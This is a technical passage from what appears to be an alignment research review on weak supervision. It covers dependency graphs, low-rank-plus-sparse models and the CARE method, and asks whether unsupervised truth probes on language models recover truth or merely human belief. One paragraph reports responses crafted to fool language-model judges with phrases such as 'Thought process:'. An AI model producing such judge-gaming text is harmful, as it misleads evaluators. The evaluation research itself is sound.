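*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) includes a task of finding mentions of chemicals causing diseases in medical abstracts. One rule looks for a form of the word "induce" between the two names. Another looks for the same pattern and also checks the pair against a database, so a sentence in which the pattern is misleading can make both rules wrong. In one project, developers had paired every rule about the words in a sentence with a rule about their lemmas (dictionary forms, such as "induce" for "induced"). The paired rules often gave identical labels, and this near-duplication made the results significantly worse.

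A dependency graph records such relations. Each source is a point, and a link joins two sources if they are still related when the true label and all other sources are fixed. Fixing the other sources removes relations that exist only through a third source. The graph's degree $d$ is the largest number of links any source has, and the graph is sparse if $d$ is small. Sparsity is a reasonable guess for hand-written rules, because two rules usually share errors only when a developer has reused a pattern, word list or database.

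According to *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022), early users of these methods had to specify the links themselves. Bach and colleagues learned them from unlabelled data. They modelled each source's label as a function of all the other sources' labels, averaging over the two possible values of $Y$. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights pushed small weights to zero, and the remaining nonzero weights became links.

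The share of pairs that the method linked varied widely. Among 233 rules for finding disease names, it selected 315 links, or 1.2% of all pairs. It linked 4% of pairs among the 33 chemical-disease rules, and 48% among 12 rules that read the polarity of electronic devices from parts sheets. These figures partly reflect the strength of the penalty, but they suggest that dependence within a small panel of rules can be far from sparse.

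Bach and colleagues also added copies of a random rule to the chemical-disease task. A model that assumed independence became more confident in the random rule as they added more copies, because the copies always agreed with each other. The model with learned links identified the copies as dependent, so they did not outweigh the real rules.

### Splitting the inverse covariance matrix

Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, find the graph from the covariances of the sources alone. They start from the inverse covariance matrix $K = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the sources together with $Y$. If the variables are normal, an entry of $K$ is zero exactly when the two variables have no link. Binary labels need an extra assumption, here that the sources fall into separate clusters related to one another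 only through $Y$.

Nobody can compute $K$ without $Y$. Unlabelled data give only $\Sigma_O$, the covariance matrix of the observed sources. The standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks connects the two:

$$\Sigma_O^{-1} = K_O - zz^\top$$

Here $K_O$ is the part of $K$ that concerns the sources, so it contains the links and is sparse if the graph is. The vector $z$ has one entry per source, proportional to the source's weight in the best linear prediction of $Y$ from all the sources. The rank-one matrix $zz^\top$ appears because the calculation leaves out $Y$. Its entries are generally all nonzero, so $\Sigma_O^{-1}$ generally has no zeros even if the graph has very few links.

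Suppose that five sources are each right 80% of the time on balanced labels, and that only sources 1 and 2 share errors, with a correlation of 0.6 given $Y$. Sources 1 and 2 agree on 87% of items and every other pair on 68%. The inverse covariance matrix then splits as follows:

| Pair | Entry of $\Sigma_O^{-1}$ | Part due to truth | Part due to a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1.566 | −0.101 | −1.465 |
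| 1 or 2 with 3, 4 or 5 | −0.162 | −0.162 | 0 |
| Any two of 3, 4 and 5 | −0.259 | −0.259 | 0 |

A researcher sees only the second column. For nine of the ten pairs, the entry fits the product of two numbers, one for each source, with 0.318 for sources 1 and 2 and 0.509 for the other three. The entry for sources 1 and 2 is about fifteen times too large for this pattern, so the researcher infers a link between them. If the researcher ignored the link and applied the formula for three sources to sources 1, 2 and 3, it would give accuracies of 93%, 93% and 71%.

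But the same matrix has another exact explanation, in which sources 1 and 2 are independent given $Y$ and right 93% of the time, while sources 3, 4 and 5 are right 71% of the time and share errors with one another. This explanation requires three links instead of one. Since both explanations fit the covariances exactly, only the preference for fewer links decides between them. With four sources instead of five, each explanation would need one link, and the preference could not decide between them.

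For larger panels, Varma and colleagues find the split by solving an optimisation problem. They look for a sparse matrix $S$, to stand for $K_O$, and a low-rank matrix $L$, to stand for $zz^\top$, that minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(S-L)\,\hat\Sigma_O\,(S-L)\right] - \mathrm{tr}(S-L) + \lambda\left(\gamma\lVert S\rVert_1 + \lVert L\rVert_*\right)$$

where $\hat\Sigma_O$ is the covariance matrix estimated from the data. The first two terms are smallest when $S - L$ equals the inverse of $\hat\Sigma_O$. The term $\lVert S\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$, and penalising it favours few links. The term $\lVert L\rVert_*$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $L$, and penalising it favours low rank. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalties. Counting links or ranks directly would make the search intractable for large panels, whereas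 this problem is convex, so standard software can find its minimum.

The resulting $S$ has many small entries that are not exactly zero, so Varma and colleagues choose a threshold and treat only entries with absolute values above it as links. They use a model with $Y$ and these links to estimate each source's accuracy and give each item a probable label. They then train an ordinary classifier on these labels.

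They tested the method on four tasks and scored the final classifier by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected:

| Task | Rules | Majority vote | Independence assumed | Links from Bach and colleagues | Links from Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive bone tumours in X-rays | 17 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
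| Chemical-disease relations | 33 | 47.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Action or romance films | 5 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| People in photographs | 3 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

The method gained an average of 3.8 points over the model that assumes independence. In the tumour task it found two clusters of three rules each, one about the sharpness of the tumour's edge and the other about its shape. These clusters make sense, which is some evidence that the links are real. The gain on photographs is harder to interpret. That task has only three sources and so three covariances, which three accuracies can usually fit exactly without any link. The one link the method found there may therefore come more from the penalties than from the data.

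### How many sources the guarantee requires

The split is unique only if the two parts look sufficiently different. If only two sources carried any information about truth, $zz^\top$ would be nearly zero except in the entries for those two, and it would look just like a link between them. Likewise, if every source had links to most others, $K_O$ could resemble a matrix of rank one. Varma and colleagues prove that the split is unique if the number of sources $m$ satisfies

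$$m \ge 40.96\, d^2 \left(\frac{c_{\max}\, a_{\max}}{c_{\min}\, a_{\min}}\right)^2$$

where $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest covariances between a source and $Y$, and $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest covariances among the sources.

The ratio in brackets is at least 1, so the condition requires at least 41 sources if $d$ is 1 and at least 1,024 if $d$ is 5. In a panel of $m$ sources, $d$ can be at most $\sqrt{m}/6.4$, which allows one link per source when $m$ is 100. If every source is linked to every other, $d$ is $m - 1$ and no panel can satisfy the condition.

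The required number of sources grows quickly as their accuracies become more unequal. If the accuracies range from 70% to 80%, with at least two sources at each end, $a_{\max}/a_{\min}$ is 1.5 and $c_{\max}/c_{\min}$ is at least 2.25, so even $d = 1$ requires at least 467 sources. If they range from 60% to 90%, the minimum is nearly 168,000.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and none of the four tasks satisfies it. The chemical-disease task has 33 rules and a listed $d$ of 14. The condition requires more than 8,000 rules for that $d$, yet the learned links improved the result. A panel of probes that fails the condition may still have a recoverable graph, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

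The theory also assumes that $Y$ has a link to every source. Varma and colleagues show that without this assumption, some graphs cannot be told apart from the data, however many items the sources label. In their example, $Y$ is linked to only one of two sources, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. A panel of probes can easily violate the assumption, since a probe that reads truth about arithmetic may be at chance on biology.

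The number of unlabelled items is a smaller problem, because a researcher can usually collect many more sentences than there are probes in the panel. The guarantee for the method of Bach and colleagues requires a number of items that grows roughly in proportion to $m \log m$. Varma and colleagues reduce this to $d^2 \log m$ when one cluster of strongly related sources dominates the panel. In their simulations with 200 sources, their method recovered the true links more often than the earlier one, with or without such a cluster. Without the cluster, neither method worked well when there were fewer items than sources.

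### When human belief reaches some or all of the probes

The model's one hidden factor could be truth or human belief $H$, as the earlier symmetry argument implies. Suppose again that $H$ matches $Y$ on 80% of sentences. Each of 20 probes reads either $Y$ or $H$ and misreads it on a random 10% of sentences. Two probes that read the same thing agree on 82% of sentences, and two that read different things agree on about 69%.

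If the hidden factor is truth, the probes that read $Y$ are independent of one another, and every pair of probes that reads $H$ has a link. If the hidden factor is $H$, the reverse holds. The number of links in each explanation depends on how the panel is divided:

| Probes that read $Y$ | Probes that read $H$ | Links if the hidden factor is $Y$ | Links if the hidden factor is $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
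| 17 | 3 | 3 | 136 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 17 | 136 | 3 |
| 0 | 20 | 190 | 0 |

With 17 probes that read truth, the method can work as intended. The three probes that read $H$ form a small cluster, much like three rules that use the same word list. The formula for three sources gives an accuracy of 90% when applied to those three alone. But a researcher who has found the links will combine only unlinked probes. For one reader of $H$ and two readers of $Y$, the formula correctly gives 74% for the reader of $H$ and 90% for each reader of $Y$.

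With 3 probes that read truth and 17 that read human belief, the covariance matrix is the same except for the numbering of the probes. The method finds three links among the probes that read truth. It estimates that these probes are right 74% of the time and the other 17 are right 90% of the time, but the true rates are the reverse. The graph is as sparse as in the successful case, and a researcher would conclude that the three best probes are a group of mediocre ones with a common fault. If no probe reads truth, the graph has no links, because a one-factor model fits $H$ exactly.

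Sparsity replaces the assumption that probes are independent given truth with the assumption that truth influences more of them than any rival factor does. With ten probes of each kind, the two explanations need the same number of links, so preferring fewer links cannot decide between them. The assumption is natural for hand-written rules, because developers write each rule to detect the correct label and any faults the rules share are accidental. This reason does not apply to probes if their fitting favours whatever is prominent in the activations or uses labels that contain human errors.

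Human belief may also influence every probe while each still depends on truth. Suppose that ten probes follow $H$ on a random quarter of sentences and $Y$ on the rest, while the other ten follow $H$ on three quarters. Each probe outputs the opposite of the variable it is following 10% of the time, so the first ten are right 86% of the time and the other ten 78%. Given truth, every pair of probes is still dependent through $H$, so the graph has all 190 possible links and $d$ is 19. The dependence left after the method accounts for truth is dense, which violates the sparsity assumption.

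A researcher may not notice, because a common influence spread over many probes produces many weak links. In this panel, the largest off-diagonal entry of $K_O$ is 0.17 in absolute value, compared with 1.465 for the linked pair among the five sources. With 200 probes in the same proportions, the largest entry would be 0.02. A threshold that keeps only strong links would remove every link, leaving the researcher with an empty graph and an estimated accuracy of about 86% for every probe, although half of the probes are right only 78% of the time.

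If all 20 probes followed $H$ equally often, every pair would have the same covariance, and a single factor blending $Y$ and $H$ would fit the matrix exactly, leaving no remainder. Counting how four probes split can reveal such a blend, as in the earlier example where the test detected a second factor, but the method of Varma and colleagues uses only pairs. When the probes differ in how they mix $Y$ and $H$, a model with several hidden factors can account for the dense remainder.

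### Whether the graph among probes could be sparse

A 2017 approach that Varma and colleagues use for comparison involves no statistics. It reads the source code of the rules and links those that rely on the same properties of the data. Applied to linear probes, it would usually link every pair, because each probe puts some weight on nearly every activation. Shared inputs don't imply shared errors, as the rotated probes showed, so these links would be little help in finding which probes err together.

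A large panel of linear probes may not be sparse. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reported fewer than 100 effective dimensions in activations of 8,192 numbers. If a thousand probes read such activations, each probe's output is nearly a weighted sum of about a hundred others, so the outputs are likely to be densely related. The guarantee requires at least 1,024 sources when $d$ is 5, and so many probes seem unlikely to have so few links each. Converting outputs to +1 and −1 weakens these relations but probably doesn't remove them. A panel of a few dozen probes is more likely to be sparse, but it is too small for the guarantee to apply unless $d$ is at most 1.

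No one appears to have published a dependency graph for truth probes with the true labels fixed. The closest measurements are of sparse autoencoder units. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of units were active on the same token in two small language models, GPT2-Small and Gemma-2-2b, and compared the counts with those expected if the units were independent. Most units behaved independently, but a small fraction formed clusters that were active together more often than chance would predict. One cluster in GPT2-Small contained eight units for the days of the week. Wider autoencoders had fewer and smaller clusters. This resembles hand-written rules, where a few sources are near-duplicates and many are unrelated.

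The graph became sparse only after thresholding. Clarke and colleagues scored each pair of units by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. This produced a very large number of weak links, and many units had a high degree. They then raised a threshold until no connected group contained more than 200 units, which left the separate clusters. A threshold can hide a dense network of weak relations here, as it can in the panel where human belief reaches every probe.

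*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also imposes sparsity by a cut-off. Its graph keeps only the 1% of pairs with the highest mutual information, after adjusting for how variable each unit is, and a clustering method then gives 814 groups of four or more units. In a dictionary of 16,384 units, 1% of pairs would still mean an average of 164 links per unit, whereas the guarantee's condition allows at most 20.

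Low average co-activation is also weak evidence of independence. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 units on activations from Pythia-160M, another small model, with about 40 units active on each input. They found that the average frequency with which two units are active together closely follows

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{p(p-1)}$$

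where $k$ is the number of active units and $p$ the number of units in use. If all 16,384 were in use, this would be about six in a million. The average is so low because few units are active at once, and it would be almost the same whether the units were independent or arranged in tight clusters.

Units that do occur together can interact strongly. Costa and Tolooshams measured how much of the energy of the rebuilt activations (their average squared length) comes from overlap between the directions of units that are active together. When the autoencoder used separate weights to detect units and to rebuild activations, positive and negative overlaps together made up roughly 40% to 50% of the energy. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that units that tend to occur together also lie near one another in activation space, far more than they would if directions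 were random. Overlapping directions could produce shared errors, but neither study measures errors.

None of these statistics conditions on $Y$. This hardly matters for units unrelated to truth, but such units are useless as label sources and violate the assumption that $Y$ is linked to every source. The relevant graph covers only the few units or probes that track truth. Researchers pick these because they match the same labels on the same sentences, so they are more likely than two random units to also respond to the same topic, sentence form or human belief. Sparse clusters among dictionary units in general are therefore poor evidence that dependence within this smaller group is sparse.

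## Low-rank-plus-sparse models with several hidden factors

When ten probes follow human belief on a quarter of sentences and ten others follow it on three quarters, a model with truth as its only hidden factor needs a direct link between every pair of probes. A model with two hidden factors, truth $Y$ and human belief $H$, needs no direct links, because the probes err independently given both. The researcher then has to work out which factor is truth.

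### What the covariances determine

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, worked out when unlabelled data determine such a model. They assume that all the variables, observed and hidden, are jointly normal. Let $K$ be the inverse covariance matrix of the sources and the hidden factors together. The inverse covariance matrix of the sources alone is then

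$$\Sigma_O^{-1} = K_O - L, \qquad L = K_{OF}\,K_F^{-1}\,K_{FO}$$

Here $K_O$ contains the direct links among sources, $K_{OF}$ has one column per hidden factor with a weight for each source, and $K_F$ describes the factors themselves. The rank of $L$ is the number of hidden factors, so it was one when truth was the only factor. To find the two parts, Chandrasekaran and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the data with one penalty on links and one on rank. Varma and colleagues later used the same penalties.

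Under the theorem's conditions, and with enough items, the method applied to a panel of $p$ sources finds the correct links, their signs and the correct number of hidden factors with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-p}$. It also estimates the entries of both matrices, with an error that shrinks as the number of items grows. A good estimate of $L$ gives the span of its columns, which contains the best weights for predicting truth from the sources. With two factors the span is a plane, so finding the best weighted vote of twenty probes only requires finding one angle.

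The theorem has two main conditions, similar to those for a single factor. Each hidden factor must influence many sources, and each source must have few links. If $h$ factors are spread almost evenly, the number of links per source can be at most of the order of $\sqrt{p/h}$, so quadrupling the number of factors halves this limit. *Discussion* (2012), a published comment on the paper, describes the risk that the split is not unique as a major challenge.

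If the network represents human belief $H$ prominently, $H$ easily meets the condition on spread, because every probe reads the same activations and many will pick it up. The method then counts $H$ as a hidden factor, just as it counts $Y$. But it counts factors separately only if the probes mix them in different proportions. If every probe gave $H$ half the weight it gave $Y$, all their shared variation would come from $2Y + H$, and $L$ would have rank one.

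### The rotation problem

Suppose that ten probes output $0.8Y + 0.4H$ and ten output $0.4Y + 0.8H$, and that each adds independent noise with variance 0.2. Let $Y$ and $H$ have variance 1 and, for the moment, no correlation. Two probes of the same kind then have a covariance of 0.80, and two of different kinds have a covariance of 0.64. But the outputs also have another description:

$$0.8Y + 0.4H = 0.6(Y+H) + 0.2(Y-H)$$
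$$0.4Y + 0.8H = 0.6(Y+H) - 0.2(Y-H)$$

The sum $Y+H$ and the difference $Y-H$ are uncorrelated too, so a researcher who has only the covariances could just as well take these as the hidden factors. Rotating the two axes through any other angle gives another pair that fits equally well. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that, in general, infinitely many arrangements of the hidden variables produce the same $L$. They therefore define success as finding the right links and the right rank, and do not try to identify individual factors.

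To get a single answer, a researcher has to add a condition, commonly that the factors' columns of weights are perpendicular. The columns for truth and human belief are not perpendicular, since the products of their entries add up to 20 × 0.32 = 6.4, but the columns for the sum and the difference are, because ten products of 0.12 cancel ten of −0.12. The condition therefore selects $Y+H$ and $Y-H$ instead of truth and human belief.

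A more realistic assumption about human belief doesn't help. If both labels are balanced and $H$ matches $Y$ on 80% of sentences, their correlation is 0.6. The sum and difference remain uncorrelated, because $\mathrm{Cov}(Y+H, Y-H) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(H) = 0$. The sum accounts for 36 times as much of each probe's variance as the difference does. But $Y+H$ is zero where people are wrong, so a vote based on it is right only half the time on those sentences and about 90% of the time overall. An average of the ten probes that lean towards truth would be right more than 99% of the time, but the covariances don't show which ten they are.

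### CARE's spectral version

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply these models to language models that act as judges, scoring or comparing pieces of text. They want to separate the quality of a text from confounders, which are other hidden factors that affect several judges' scores, such as a preference for long answers. Their spectral version has four steps:

1. Compute the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores.
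2. Split it into a sparse part and a low-rank part $L$, with penalties on links and on rank.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $L$, each of which has one weight per judge.
4. Treat the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as quality and weight the judges accordingly.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the rotation problem by assuming that the hidden factors have no direct links with one another and that their columns of weights are perpendicular. If the factors also differ in strength, the eigenvectors are the true columns up to order and sign. The columns are perpendicular when, for example, each judge responds to only one factor. Probes that mix truth and human belief violate the perpendicularity assumption, and a correlation between $Y$ and $H$ is hard to reconcile with the assumption of no direct links.

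The fourth step assumes that quality produces the strongest shared variation, while confounders are weaker or affect only a few judges. The eigenvalues of $L$ are a poor measure of strength in a large panel, however. If each source has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a factor has eigenvalue $s$ in the part of the covariance matrix that the factors produce, its eigenvalue in $L$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{s}{s+\sigma^2}$$

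In the panel of twenty probes with uncorrelated $Y$ and $H$, $s$ is 14.4 for the sum and 1.6 for the difference, but their eigenvalues in $L$ are 4.93 and 4.44. With two hundred probes in the same proportions, the eigenvalues are 4.99 and 4.94. Both approach $1/\sigma^2$ as the panel grows, although the sum accounts for nine times as much variance as the difference. A small sampling error could then reverse their order, and if some probes are noisier than others, the order comes to depend on the noise instead of the factors' strength.

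To handle columns that are not perpendicular, Zhao and colleagues propose subtracting the other eigenvectors from the leading one, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. In their simulations this reduced the error when confounders overlapped with quality and slightly increased it when they did not. But an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, and the formula does not specify which sign to use. In the panel of twenty probes, one sign gives the ten probes that lean towards truth about 19 times the weight of the ten that lean towards human belief, and the opposite sign reverses this ratio.

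### Three groups and four classes

Averages of three-way products contain information that covariances lack. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012) show in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* that, in many models with hidden variables, the table of these averages is a sum of simple terms, one for each hidden class. Tables of pairwise averages are also such sums, but many different sets of terms add up to the same table. Only one set adds up to the table of three-way averages, under a condition that Anandkumar and colleagues call mild, and they give an algorithm for finding it.

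The tensor version of CARE uses this result. It treats the four combinations of a two-valued quality $Q$ and a two-valued confounder $C$ as four classes of any size, so $Q$ and $C$ may be correlated. The links from the sparse part are used to divide the judges into three groups with no strong links between them. If the groups are independent given both $Q$ and $C$, the three-way averages are

$$T = \sum_{q,c} \pi_{qc}\; \mu^{(1)}_{qc} \otimes \mu^{(2)}_{qc} \otimes \mu^{(3)}_{qc}$$

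where $\pi_{qc}$ is the share of items in a class and $\mu^{(1)}_{qc}$ lists the average scores that the judges in group 1 give to that class. Each entry of $T$ is the average product of three scores, one from each group. In a simulation with twelve judges, Zhao and colleagues found that dividing them according to their links, instead of at random, reduced the error in the estimated averages by more than a factor of ten.

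The required number of items grows with $1/\pi_{\min}^2$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of the smallest class. If true and false sentences are equally common and people are right about 80% of each, the smallest class has 10% of the sentences. If people are right about 95% of each, the smallest class has 2.5%, and the bound requires sixteen times as many items. This is a modest obstacle for probes, since unlabelled sentences are easy to collect.

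Symmetry causes a more serious problem. Suppose that true and false sentences are equally common, that people are wrong equally often about both, and that reversing both $Y$ and $H$ reverses each probe's average output around some midpoint. In any group, the average outputs for the four classes are then $c+v$, $c-v$, $c+u$ and $c-u$, where $c$ lists the probes' midpoints. The products of three deviations cancel in $T$, leaving only averages and pairwise products, so the rotation problem returns. The decomposition would be unstable on data close to this symmetry.

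Allman and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the joint pattern of labels in a group as one variable, instead of using each source's average separately. Two probes with +1 and −1 labels have four possible patterns. If one follows $H$ on a quarter of sentences and the other on three quarters, the four classes have linearly independent pattern frequencies. Six such probes, in three pairs that are independent given $Y$ and $H$, are therefore enough to determine all four classes. Allman and colleagues assume the number of classes is known.

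As with the groups that Steinhardt and Liang's method recovers, even a perfect solution gives four classes without names, and a researcher who wants a true-or-false label has to put each class on one of two sides. There are $2^4 = 16$ ways to do this, of which two put every class on the same side. The other fourteen form seven pairs that differ only in which side counts as true, so there are seven ways to split the classes:

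- Four splits separate a single class from the other three, such as sentences that are both true and believed from all the rest.
- One split separates true sentences from false ones.
- One split separates sentences that people believe from those they reject.
- One split separates sentences that people judge correctly from those they judge wrongly.

The sizes of the classes can narrow the choice of split. If true and false sentences are equally common and people are usually right about both, the two large classes are those where $H$ matches $Y$. Truth separates the two large classes from each other and the two small classes from each other, and human belief is the only other split that does this. If two groups of people have different beliefs and the network represents both, there are eight classes and 127 possible splits.

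CARE uses the weights in the leading eigenvector of $L$ to score each class from its average outputs, and it assigns the two highest-scoring classes to good quality. With ten probes of each kind, this eigenvector weights every probe equally. True, believed sentences then score highest and false, disbelieved sentences score lowest. The two classes where people are wrong tie, so sampling error would determine whether the result follows truth or human belief. The tensor version can therefore solve the rotation problem and still fail for the same reason as the spectral version. Zhao and colleagues also allow a few labelled items to be used to name the classes.

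### Results with language models as judges

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks with 11 to 20 separate language models as judges, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Six of the benchmarks require numerical scores for items such as simplified sentences, answers to questions or conference papers. On all six, the spectral version of CARE had a lower average error than majority voting, plain averaging and two weak-supervision methods. The largest improvement they report is 26.8%, over majority voting on UltraFeedback, a set of rated assistant responses. The improvement over plain averaging on UltraFeedback was about 9%.

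The other six benchmarks require a choice between two labels or two responses, and the results were less consistent. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Plain average | Dawid and Skene | CARE, spectral | CARE, tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferred response) | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU (better response) | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
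| PKU (safer response) | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP (preferred response) | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize (preferred summary) | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

The spectral version did worse than plain averaging on both PKU benchmarks and on SHP, where it was close to chance. The Dawid and Skene model fell to 55% on the PKU benchmarks, where averaging reached about 72%. Learned weights can therefore be less accurate than plain averaging. The tensor version beat averaging on all six benchmarks, although another method, MACE, did slightly better than the tensor version on the PKU safety benchmark. These results are some evidence that modelling a second factor helps when the decomposition can use three-way products.

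Zhao and colleagues used labels to set the penalty strengths, based on performance on a validation set of 15% of the data. The reference answers are also mostly human ratings or preferences. This matters more than the tuning for telling truth from human belief, because a method that recovered $H$ perfectly would score very well on such benchmarks.

One test used responses that were wrong by construction, because they contained no real answer, only text that tends to fool language-model judges. For the phrase "Thought process:", majority voting accepted 67% of the responses and the tensor version accepted none. For "Solution", they accepted 56% and 37%, respectively. The test doesn't measure how many correct answers the tensor version would accept, so a method that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

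### From judges to probes

Linear probes on one network have no noise of their own, unlike separate judge models that each compute a score with different weights, because the probes' outputs are exact weighted sums of the same activations. If there are more probes than activations, the covariance matrix of their outputs has no inverse, which CARE needs for its first step. Smaller sets of probes will have a similar problem if the activations have few effective dimensions, as in Llama-3.3-70B. Converting outputs to +1 and −1 usually makes the inverse exist, but near-duplicate probes will still have nearly the same outputs.

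The assumption that direct links are few is doubtful for both language-model judges and probes on one network. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes the dependence among judges as dense, and attributes it to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts. Probes on one network share all of its training data and its whole architecture. Any source of noise in the activations that reaches many probes acts as another hidden factor, so a model with only two hidden factors would leave much of the dependence unexplained.

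Judges are more likely than probes to satisfy the assumption that confounders affect only a few sources. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues added two simple programs, one of which scored answers by length, to a panel of ten language models and two human raters. The second factor that CARE found had a weight of 0.74 on the length program and 0.60 on one small language model, but almost no weight on most other judges. The leading factor had substantial weights on several of the stronger models and on both people. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest preferring factors with balanced weights across competent judges. This rule would reject a preference for length, but it would accept human belief if most probes picked it up.

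The tensor version needs three groups that are independent given both hidden factors. Judges from different developers are reasonable candidates, although their training texts overlap. Grouping probes by layer or input wording is less promising, because a network's mistaken belief can affect every group, in which case the four classes no longer account for the dependence between groups.

Judges and probes also agree for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues instruct every judge to rate a stated quality, so that quality is probably a strong shared influence on their ratings. A probe receives no such instruction, and what it reads depends on how it was fitted.

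### Whether truth is the strongest factor

The spectral rule would work for probes if truth were the strongest factor they share, and some evidence suggests it might be. On all six scoring benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues found that the leading factor gave lower error than any other factor they recovered, although two of the benchmarks had no other factor of meaningful size. Within a single network, Roger's random probes succeeded on some easy datasets, which suggests that truth can account for much of the variation in activations, while human belief may account for less.

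A vote among probes can succeed without isolating truth. If truth $Y$ and human belief $H$ are each +1 or −1, the sign of $\alpha Y + \beta H$ equals $Y$ whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $|\beta|$. Suppose that twelve of twenty probes have loadings of 0.8 on $Y$ and 0.4 on $H$, and the other eight have loadings of 0.4 on $Y$ and 0.8 on $H$. Their average output is $0.64Y + 0.56H$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On sentences where people are wrong, the sign of the average is right 79% of the time, or 99% with two hundred probes in the same proportions.

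If the proportions are reversed, those figures become 21% and less than 1%. So if a modest majority of probes lean towards human belief, a large panel will be wrong on almost every sentence where people are wrong. Such a majority is plausible, since unsupervised probes have followed a stated opinion or political leaning instead of the correct answer in several experiments.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated a stronger confounder. Each of three groups had twelve features, of which three depended only on quality, eight only on the confounder and one on both. As the confounder's effect grew, the spectral version's accuracy fell towards chance, while the tensor version remained accurate. But they gave the tensor version the correct groups and used a small labelled set to decide which classes meant good quality. The decomposition would also have been ambiguous if every feature had depended on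 only one of the two variables, because of the symmetry of the four equally common classes.

Exchanging $Y$ and $H$ leaves every covariance the same, so unlabelled covariances can't show whether truth is the stronger factor in a given panel. That requires other evidence, such as anchor labels or knowledge of how the network represents human belief.

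## Evidence that could separate truth from human belief

### Anchor labels

Unlabelled data don't determine which hidden factor is truth, so the most direct remedy is to add a few labels. A researcher can use some sentences with trusted labels as anchors and keep the factor that matches them. The model with two-valued truth $Y$ and human belief $H$ had four classes of sentence and fourteen useful ways to sort them into true and false. If the anchors are easy sentences, about which people are right, they establish that the true, believed class counts as true and the false, disbelieved class counts as false. Four sortings still fit: truth, human belief, "both true and believed", and "either true or believed".

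One correctly labeled anchor among the true sentences that people disbelieve, and one among the false sentences that people believe, would separate truth from human belief, but a random sample of anchors may contain neither. If people are right about 80% of sentences, the chance that 20 random anchors include no sentence that people get wrong is about 1%. If the researcher picks only sentences that are easy to label, and people are right about 99% of those, the chance is 82%, and it takes about 300 anchors to bring it below 5%.

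Looking directly for statements on which truth and human belief disagree takes less work. Specialists have corrected many popular misconceptions, and a few dozen statements like "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would separate truth from popular opinion, but not from the specialists' opinion. As with probes fitted to human labels, a factor that reproduces the labellers' beliefs matches every anchor by construction, so adding more anchors of the same kind can only favour that factor over truth.

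*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an exact version of this problem for probes fitted with labels. If the true answer and the prescribed answer coincide in all the fitting data, a probe can fail later even though the true answer is still linearly recoverable from the activations. The remedy is to include cases where the two answers differ in the fitting data. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, reach a related result with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects an agent's decisions and rewards. They show that correct feedback in training can, under certain circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. However, labellers can't guarantee correct feedback on questions beyond their own knowledge.

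Labels based on events do not depend on the labellers' opinions. A researcher can record what people expect to happen, wait, and then label each statement by the outcome. Such items show directly where $Y$ and the labellers' beliefs differ. They are slow to collect, and they cover only questions that observation can eventually settle. Many outcomes also depend partly on chance, so even an excellent network would get some wrong.

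### A short list of truth-like features

In 2022 Burns argued that it would take very little extra information to pick out a network's own belief $M$. He expected a large network to represent only a few truth-like features consistently, such as whether a statement is true and whether a human would think it true. A standing record of what Bill Gates thinks about every statement, for example, would be of little use to the network unless a prompt called for it. A researcher could find one feature with a method like contrast-consistent search, then keep searching for others that also have a low loss but are decorrelated from those already found, until there were no more. Burns guessed that one to three bits would then be enough to identify $M$, which means choosing among two to eight candidates.

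He proposed to supply the last bit without labels, by adding to the unlabelled data many questions that a very capable network can answer and no human can, such as whether a newly designed protein will fold into a given shape. On these questions, the feature for $H$, what a human would say, should give outputs near 0.5, while the feature for $M$ should give a confident answer. The loss for contrast-consistent search penalises outputs near 0.5, so the added questions would push the search away from $H$.

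People are often confident and wrong, however. A commenter on Burns's proposal pointed out that someone who has seen convincing but faked evidence will not be undecided. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. This is a reasonable reply, since it's much easier to know that nobody has an opinion on a question than to know the answer. But the network learned about human belief from text, and people seldom write about questions on which they have no opinion. A feature that predicts what a writer would assert might therefore give a confident output even where most people have no opinion. Also, an output near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the network is undecided, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warned.

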